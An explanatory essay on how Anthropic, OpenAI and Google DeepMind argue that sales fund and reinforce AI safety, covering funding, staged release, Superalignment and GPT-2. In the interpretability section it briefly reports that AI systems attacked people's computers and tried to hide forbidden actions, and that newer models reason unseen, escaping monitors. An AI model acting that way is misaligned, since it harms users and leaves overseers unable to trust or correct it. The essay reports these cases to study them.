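# How Frontier AI Companies Argue That Commercial Success Makes AI Safer

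## What the companies claim, and how the claim arose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are three of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Leaders of all three have warned that AI could do enormous harm, yet the companies build and sell it. The main defence of doing so despite the danger is the reinforcement claim, that a company's commercial success and the safety of AI strengthen each other. According to this argument, sales pay for safety research, and careful companies win customers, staff and influence over their rivals.

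Frontier AI companies and their leaders have given serious warnings about the technology they build. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI committed to operating as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, were existential. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin that the AI hacking incidents of 2026 were early warnings and that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). These warnings raise the question of why people who believe them would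 build the technology and sell it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made much the same argument. They say that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that how dangerous it is will depend on how it is built. Only people working with the most capable systems can learn enough, or have enough influence, to change the outcome. Those systems cost far more than donors will give, so the builder needs investors and customers. Each step can be disputed. Someone who thinks governments could halt development has no reason to accept the rest of the argument, which is presumably why Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

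A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an official test in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A model would count as frontier if it passed thresholds on a set of benchmarks chosen and updated by a standards body. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes misalignment as behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to explain why alignment may get harder as systems improve, since a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

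Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as misuse that kills great numbers of people, or loss of human control over AI. A business may stop paying for a chatbot that invents a refund policy, but it may be satisfied with a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen. Much of the dispute over the reinforcement claim depends on whether its defenders mean safety from everyday product failures or from catastrophe. A safety framework is a company's written policy tying levels of AI capability to required safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework.

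### How the three companies came to it

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014. Anonymous sources told the technology site The Information that the sale was conditional on Google setting up an internal ethics board. The Mail & Guardian repeated the report and added that Google confirmed the deal but would give no details, so the account of the terms rests on those sources. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a board on ethics and safety, according to *Book review*, an appraisal of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. Such a board is a check on a commercial owner. People who ask for one expect profit and caution to conflict sometimes, which is close to the opposite of expecting them to strengthen each other.

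OpenAI began in December 2015 with a similar suspicion of commerce. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticises OpenAI's later restructuring, reproduces an email from the founding period. Its writer thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, the founders believed a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for the job. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 the organisation stated its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

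In early 2017, according to OpenAI's account of its dealings with its co-founder Elon Musk, the founders began calculating how much computing power AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Over its whole life, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The account gives only OpenAI's side of a dispute, but the gap is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter.

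In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter containing two commitments that bear on what followed. The first was to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI believed that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The second was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing it could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The Charter gives outsiders no say in whether a rival counts as value-aligned or how close it is to AGI, and it is hard to see how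 anyone could have forced OpenAI to keep the second commitment.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but by then Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had restated its guiding principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without repeating the promise. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before proceeding further. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treats the new text as a turn from the distant future towards the present.

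OpenAI turned to investors in March 2019, when it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with OpenAI's aims less than four years earlier. In October Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (*OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, Fortune, 2019).

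OpenAI's 2019 announcement contains only part of the reinforcement claim. In it, OpenAI argued for taking investors' money but not yet for selling products. The company wrote that it could build the most value by focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. The idea that releasing AI to the public is itself a way to make it safer came later. According to Axios, Altman and his colleagues came to think that wide use would let people get used to the technology and would quickly expose its flaws.

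Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Fortune (2026), reporting on the company's plans to go public, dates its founding to 2021 and names the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei as its heads. At OpenAI, he had been vice-president of research and she had been vice-president of safety and policy, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an outsider's account of the company's early years based partly on conversations with staff, reports that staff described the founders as the people who had led OpenAI's work on safety and policy. A commenter called this misleading because Dario Amodei had also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two landmark language models. Both descriptions can be true, and Anthropic itself credits its founding team with leading the effort to train GPT-3. The founders had done as much as anyone to make AI more capable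 and had also come to fear it, and they meant the company to act on both their expertise and their fear.

### Four mechanisms

The reinforcement claim is really four claims about cause and effect, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The most obvious link between commercial success and safety is money. Anthropic holds that serious safety research needs frontier models, which are expensive. A reader of *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* asked why Anthropic had to be a "top player" when it could just say that it wanted to work with large models. The author's understanding was that philanthropy would not cover the best current models, let alone future ones, so the company needed investment and revenue. Being a major player would also give it a voice in policy. If revenue funds safety, spending on safety research should rise with sales. OpenAI makes a similar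 argument, but more about capital than sales. Its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that pursuing the mission once again requires more capital than the company had imagined.

OpenAI puts more weight on learning from release. It calls this iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps, learning from their use, and applying the lessons to the next release. OpenAI reasons that if AGI arrived in one jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, the only way to prepare would be to practise for that moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as it at first did with GPT-2. OpenAI instead expects AGI to be one point along a series of steadily more useful systems, so that each system is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If this is right, public use will reveal dangers that testing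 missed, early enough for the company to deal with them. If progress is less gradual than OpenAI supposes, the lessons from one model would be a poor guide to its successor.

The idea that customers reward care is the least developed of the four in the companies' own writing. Amodei says in one sentence that customers sometimes put the same kind of pressure on rivals that job candidates do. In the 2023 statement, Anthropic observes that techniques for making models more helpful, honest and harmless often have economic value, and that showing this may give developers a reason to invest in safety. If the idea is right, buyers choosing between two equally capable models should prefer the one from the more careful company. Neither passage gives a reason to think that customers will pay for protection against catastrophes that would mostly harm other people.

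The remaining mechanism is example, where one company behaves well and its rivals follow. Anthropic stresses this more than anyone, but OpenAI makes a version of the argument too. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the safety commitments that 16 leading AI companies signed at a global summit. It has also written that its pursuit of leadership "can inspire other organizations to advance the mission too". As evidence, it cites new work on safety and vibrant competition from products similar to ChatGPT, though a critic would call that competition a race.

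Google DeepMind has argued the point less explicitly than the other two. Its closest statement of a position is a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, who was then chief executive and had become chair by October, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Companies would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis lists sufficient funding for safety research among the good practices that these companies should be encouraged to adopt, whereas someone who trusted the revenue mechanism would expect the funding to follow from success. The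 difference is probably due in part to DeepMind having belonged since 2014 to a company already rich from advertising, so that it never had to explain to donors why it had started selling products.

### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition in which one company's responsible practices push rivals to match them. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions because its rivals might. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways a race to the top can work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals who want to hire them have to match those practices. When a company shares detailed analyses of risk, the public can oversee the industry better.

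On Amodei's definition, Anthropic helps by showing that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then induce others to adopt it. He says the phrase does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe ...". That is a natural way to understand a company that calls AI dangerous and keeps releasing stronger models, but it would make speed itself a safety measure.

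Amodei gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so the only evidence here is the testimony of someone who is well placed to know but has an interest in the claim.

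A nonprofit laboratory or a university could publish safety techniques and risk analyses without selling anything. In the companies' argument, commercial success matters because it gives a company more influence over its competitors. Amodei thinks the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind, but works better for the leader, which can push others harder to raise their standards. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

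### How strong a claim each company makes

On a weak reading, the reinforcement claim is only that a company can make money without making AI more dangerous. On a middle reading, commercial success and safety help each other on balance, after counting any harm from competition. On a strong reading, competition alone will make AI safe enough, without laws or agreements. The differences matter because evidence for the weak reading gives little support to the middle one, and refuting the strong reading does not refute the middle one.

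Anthropic asserts the middle reading. Amodei says the company was founded on the idea that AI would be less dangerous overall with Anthropic in the world than without it, and he believes the company's record supports this. The claim is counterfactual, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the evidence has to come from how the separate mechanisms perform.

OpenAI also asserts the middle reading, most plainly when discussing release. It has called the separation of safety from capability a false dichotomy, arguing that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. But in the same passage it said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, which suggests that the two do not automatically rise together. It also said that the balance of benefit and harm from deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its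 plans.

Hassabis goes no further than the weak reading in the essay and remarks described here, and some of what he says counts against the middle reading. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports his warning in July 2026 that an intense commercial and geopolitical race is making AI's risks worse. Some years earlier, after the success of ChatGPT, he told Mallaby "This is wartime", as quoted in *Book review*. Mallaby concluded that the incentives for gradualism had crumbled.

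None of the three companies asserts the strong reading, and their chief executives have contradicted it. Altman wrote that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, judged that the measures safety advocates had mostly sought until then, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were not enough. Three months later he wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully agreed with that sentence and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

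The companies' legal arrangements fit this more modest view because they provide for cases where profit and safety conflict. OpenAI said it capped returns to avoid an incentive to capture value without limit and so risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

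## Paying for safety research with revenue from frontier models

The funding works as a loop. A company sells access to its models, raises money from investors, and spends much of that money on the computing power to train a frontier model. Its safety researchers study the model, and what they learn makes the company's products more reliable, which brings in more sales. If the researchers also publish their methods, rivals can copy them for free, so research funded by one company's sales can also make other companies' models safer.

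The loop can fail at any of these steps. A company can spend its revenue on computing power without reserving any for safety research. It may limit its safety team's experiments on a frontier model to times when the product teams leave capacity free. If the researchers find a problem, the company may not adopt a solution that makes the product slower or less useful. It may also keep a valuable result to itself.

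### Why safety research might need frontier models

Small models are cheap, and a university can run them, so the argument depends on small models being inadequate. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking so:

- Many of the most serious worries may arise only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
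- Researchers need to see how methods and properties change as models grow, because they care most about models that do not exist yet.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected such evidence to come only from large models.

These reasons are not equally strong. Studying how a method changes with size takes a range of models, most of them smaller than the frontier. A method that needed a large model in 2023 needs a capable model today, but not necessarily the most capable one. The worry about near-human systems is a stronger reason to stay at the frontier, because a dangerous ability may show up first in the newest model. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out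 its reasoning, which makes it harder to supervise by reading what it writes. Someone with only the earlier models could have guessed this would happen but could not have measured it.

All four are reasons to have access to a frontier model, not to sell one, and a company can have access without selling. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but put safety research ahead of public release, and deployed the model only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The argument for selling is based on cost, since a company that intends to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new models.

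Anthropic admitted in the same essay that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

### What the loop predicts, and how to measure it

If the loop works as its defenders describe, safety spending should rise with revenue, and some of it should go to problems that no customer would pay to solve. The companies should also publish their results in enough detail for others to use them.

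Even the prediction about spending is ambiguous, because "rise with revenue" could refer to the amount spent on safety or to safety's share of total spending. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year, 10% of it on safety, and later grows to spend $10 billion a year, 3% of it on safety. Its safety spending has tripled, from $100 million to $300 million, but its spending on everything else has grown more than tenfold, from $900 million to $9.7 billion. A chief executive who cited record safety funding and a critic who cited safety's record-low share of the budget would both be correct.

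Which side is right depends on the kind of problem. Some safety research resembles a search for a proof, where the amount of work needed is fixed and tripling the budget gets it done sooner, regardless of what the rest of the company is doing. Other work grows with the models, because every new release needs testing and a million AI agents need more watching than a thousand. For that work, the share is the better measure, and OpenAI seemed to have it in mind when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase.

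It is also unclear which research counts as safety research. Anthropic's 2023 essay divides its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether the models really are aligned and how well the training works). Alignment capabilities are hard to classify because they include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and did a great deal to make chatbots saleable. Anthropic noted that people in the field often debate whether this "really" was safety research, and maintained that it was. The overlap continues in its current teams. Its page *Alignment* describes one team that studies the risks of AI models and also develops the ideal persona for Claude, its commercial assistant. An accountant could honestly classify that team's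 whole budget as safety spending, or a good part of it as product design.

### How much money there is, and how much goes to safety

Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator give the clearest view of how much money a frontier company has to work with. In the 2 November 2026 version, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion in the same quarter of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

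Most of Anthropic's net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, came from an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Operating results are a better measure of whether sales can pay for research. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, so sales covered about 96% of operating costs.

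This is good evidence for the early part of the loop. One quarter's revenue was more than a hundred times what donors ever gave OpenAI's nonprofit. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. If Anthropic had spent just 1% of that on safety research, the total would have been $175 million, which is also more than those donors ever gave. A defender can therefore concede that safety research gets a small share of the money and still argue that no charity could have matched the amount.

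But the 1% figure is invented, and no real one appears to be public. Nolan cites revenue, expenses, margins and computing commitments from the amended filing, but no figure for safety research. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have published how much of its computing power its safety teams use.

Anthropic's filings show that it has already committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Rijo puts the period covered at two decades. At the third quarter's rate of sales, the total equals about thirteen years of revenue. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the original filing and the amendment. Obligations this large put pressure on Anthropic to keep sales up, and no comparable contract protects safety research's share of revenue.

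A lack of cash can hardly be what holds safety research back at present. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, calculated from the original filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He read the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted investors to see a company with a big mission that is otherwise as normal as possible.

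The filing's provisions on mission and profit let a few people decide how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company tells investors that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose allows generous spending on safety but sets no minimum.

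### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies that has quantified its commitment. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

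The pledge was smaller than it sounded because OpenAI promised a fifth of a fixed amount of computing power, which was bound to become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. If its computing power had grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full with 2% of the new total. Still, this was a specific commitment to work on a long-term problem with no obvious customer, which is exactly what the loop is supposed to pay for.

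The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and redistributed its work. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Axios reported. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for more. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They gave no figure to dispute Leike's point about computing power, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one since.

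OpenAI had the computing power and had publicly promised some of it to safety, but by these accounts the team still could not get it. A defender could say that one mismanaged team does not refute a general mechanism, and that OpenAI went on doing safety research. Both points are fair. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field by Arb Research, lists OpenAI teams for alignment, interpretability, robustness, preparedness and several other subjects, but finds no named successor to Superalignment. A list of teams doesn't show how large they are, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the company now spends more or less on the problem that Superalignment existed to solve.

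### Google DeepMind's missing figures

Google DeepMind has published even less about its finances. Arb Research puts DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, but that figure covers the whole company and leaves out most of the real cost, such as the computing power for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Nobody can use it to calculate the share spent on safety.

The leaders of Google DeepMind's main team for the safety of advanced AI wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. This limited evidence is consistent with the argument that revenue pays for more safety research, but the team's share of the company would still have shrunk if the company as a whole grew faster.

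The survey's list of Google DeepMind's safety papers is more useful for testing the other predictions. One paper tests whether models can act stealthily and whether they understand their own situation, which few customers would think to ask for. In another, the company's researchers report that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable pieces, did poorly on practical tasks, and that they were giving the tool a lower priority. Publishing that result helps other laboratories avoid repeating the failure but doesn't help sell a product. So Google DeepMind does share some work without evident product value, though it has the support of Google's advertising money.

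### Shares set aside for the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have also linked commercial success to the public good by setting aside part of their equity. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the company's value rose from a baseline of 100 to 150 and the board added the full 2%, the fund's value would more than double, from 5 to 10.5 (7% of 150).

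In principle, this ties public benefit to success more strongly than any safety budget does, but the increases depend on the board, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Amodei has cited it as one of several costly choices Anthropic made for safety, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

However, Anthropic did not set up the fund to pay for safety research. Its examples of what the fund might do are large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and it discusses workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Research on safety and interpretability stays inside the company because, Anthropic says, such activities "have both a public benefit component and for-profit value". That statement supports the part of the loop in which safety research improves products. But it gives no reason to keep safety research with no for-profit value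 in the company, and Anthropic does not name such research as a use for the fund.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for technical protection against risks from AI. It did not say how much would go to each or when it would spend the money. If only a tenth went to AI resilience, that would still be $2.5 billion, a very large sum for a field funded mostly by grants. But until the foundation pays the money out, the commitment depends on OpenAI's future value, which gives the foundation's directors a reason to want that value to keep rising.

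### Whether customers steer the research

A company that pays for safety research out of sales may come to prefer research that helps sales. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, described a change that could be an example. For years the team had pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how the components produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

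This change can be read as a response to commercial pressure. Eighteen months is the planning horizon of a business. The work that lost priority was the most academic part of the programme, and the work that gained it includes tools for monitoring models in use, some of which Anthropic already runs on its products. Such tools can also bring in revenue. Amodei has argued in an essay on interpretability that customers keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A company that could show how its model reasons would have a new market among those customers.

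The reasons Lindsey gives all concern safety. Models increasingly reason without writing it down, a trend OpenAI has also reported in GPT-6 Astra, so methods that rely on written reasoning may stop catching problems. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. The plan to explain fully how a model works had also proved difficult. A team with no customers might have made the same choice if it believed that very powerful AI was near and that a perfect theory would arrive too late.

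Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and Smith, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to direct work on problems that stand in the way of AGI going well. Two rival teams are more likely to reach the same conclusion because of something they both learned about the science than because of a sales target at one of them. The comparison would be stronger evidence if one of the teams worked at a university, since both belong to companies that sell models.

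The safety explanation fits the details better. Lindsey's team spends much of its time investigating misconduct by Anthropic's own models and explaining it in public, which a commercial motive would not easily explain. But a safety motive does not ensure that the neglected work gets done. If the loop works as described, revenue will pay for research on problems with no product value, including some that will take longer than 18 months. If researchers who depend on that revenue keep finding good reasons to work on near-term problems, someone else will have to work on the longer-term ones.

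### Whether outsiders could do the work

Outside researchers already do some safety research using methods that the companies publish. Researchers at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It measures how small changes in the model's internal activity affect what comes later, averaged over many examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better version from Anthropic's programme for research fellows. Some examples add so much noise that they spoil the average, so the new version sorts the examples into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also includes an improvement previously posted on the web forum LessWrong. The fellows' project released its code, along with a demonstration on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

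Here the loop's last step worked as promised, because the company shared a method and got back an improved version. The case also shows that researchers can sometimes do interpretability research on models their employer didn't build. But outsiders can't tell from studying an open model whether the newest closed model has some ability that the open one lacks, and they need the developer's permission to find out.

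Outside evaluators' access has so far come with conditions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected later work to have different terms, since Anthropic had by then announced much fuller access for outside evaluators.

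Outsiders with that kind of access could probably do most of what Anthropic calls alignment science. They could look for deception in a new model, study its internal activity and gather the evidence of danger that Anthropic said only large models could supply. They would still need a lot of computing power, which a developer could lend them or a government could buy. But they could not change how the developer trains its next model. Anthropic made this point in 2023, when it wrote that safety research is not enough and that an organisation must also know how to build the results into real systems quickly. This is a good reason for every company that trains frontier models to employ safety researchers and listen to them, but a weaker reason for safety researchers to found another such company, because the case for doing so depends on whether the existing companies would have listened.

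## Learning about safety by releasing models in steps

A company's researchers can test only for the failures they think of. OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that the public will run into the other failures anyway, and that it is better for this to happen while the systems are still fairly weak.

### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It proposed a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", releasing less powerful systems first so that nobody would have only one chance to get a problem right. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander restated the idea as the claim that people can prepare better for superintelligence when change is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about.

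*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) tied the policy to OpenAI's forecast of gradual progress. OpenAI listed three benefits of releasing systems along the way: it learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people benefit from AI. By April 2026 the emphasis had shifted to society's adaptation, with Altman writing that society needs time to contend with each level of AI capability in turn. He added that OpenAI did not intend gradual release to be its only safety strategy, since it also had to make the systems themselves safe.

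The three benefits depend on different things. OpenAI learns from a release only if someone notices the model's failures, and society gets time to adapt only if the releases are far enough apart. A company that released a stronger model every month would still be releasing in steps, but thirty-six models would come out while a legislature took three years to pass a law. Getting the benefits of AI sooner may be an excellent reason to release a model, but it is not a safety benefit, and a company has to weigh it against the risks, as the maker of any other product would.

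### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails badly in one use out of a million. If testers try 10,000 prompts, the chance that they see the failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. If the public uses the chatbot ten million times a day, the failure happens about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of catching it before release, the testers would have needed about three million prompts.

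A model can also pass a large test and still have rare failures. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures a day.

With the same numbers, starting with a small group of users would reduce the failures that happen before a fix. Suppose the developer takes four days after the first failure to notice the pattern and fix it. About forty more failures would be expected in that time if everyone had the model, compared with 0.4 if only 1% of users had it. The developer would also learn more slowly from the smaller release, waiting ten days on average for the first failure.

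But if a single failure can cause a catastrophe, the company first learns of the problem when the harm happens. Rare catastrophes also give little warning. At ten million uses a day, a failure that happens once in ten billion uses would occur about once every thousand days, so there is a 69% chance that a whole year would pass without it. The company could then honestly report a perfect record for that year.

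These calculations assume that every use carries the same small risk and that test prompts resemble real ones. If people use the model in ways testers didn't imagine, even a test of three million prompts may miss the failure. This possibility strengthens OpenAI's case for release when failures are mild, but it also makes release more dangerous when they are serious.

For learning by release to work as OpenAI describes, then, several things have to be true:

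- Each model differs only a little from the last, so that the lessons carry over.
- The developer can reverse the harm, or at least stop it from growing.
- Someone notices the failures and can trace them to the model.
- The developer and society have time to respond.
- Models behave in use as they do in tests, so that a fix that passes the tests also works for the public.

### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

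OpenAI first tried releasing in steps with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but its longer passages often turned into gibberish, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

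In August OpenAI released a version half the size of the full model. OpenAI wrote that by then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. In November OpenAI released the full version, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Other developers had released larger language models in the meantime, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

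OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, each version larger than the last. Anyone could download them, and OpenAI could neither recall them nor monitor how people used them. Any harm would have been hard to reverse, so there was good reason to start with the weakest version.

The feared wave of misuse did not come, and Altman now calls the concern "a misplaced worry". Jack Clark worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Looking back after five years, in remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he concluded that it is hard to know when a risk will arrive and how large and severe it will be. That difficulty supports learning from use rather than planning from theory, but it also makes it hard to be confident that the next worry will be misplaced too.

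In 2025 OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was closely involved in discussions of the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared its lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a jump.

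Brundage was more concerned about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would treat people who raise concerns as alarmists and let the company "just keep shipping" unless they had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment. The closest to a reply is Altman's remark a year later that the GPT-2 worry, though misplaced, led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. His remark fits Brundage's history better than OpenAI's 2025 version does, because it treats GPT-2 as the beginning of the present policy. OpenAI's own posts from 2019 already described a staged process meant to help it learn and to set an example. They count against the argument, which a defender of the 2025 version could make, that OpenAI discovered the policy by finding out that it had been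 too careful.

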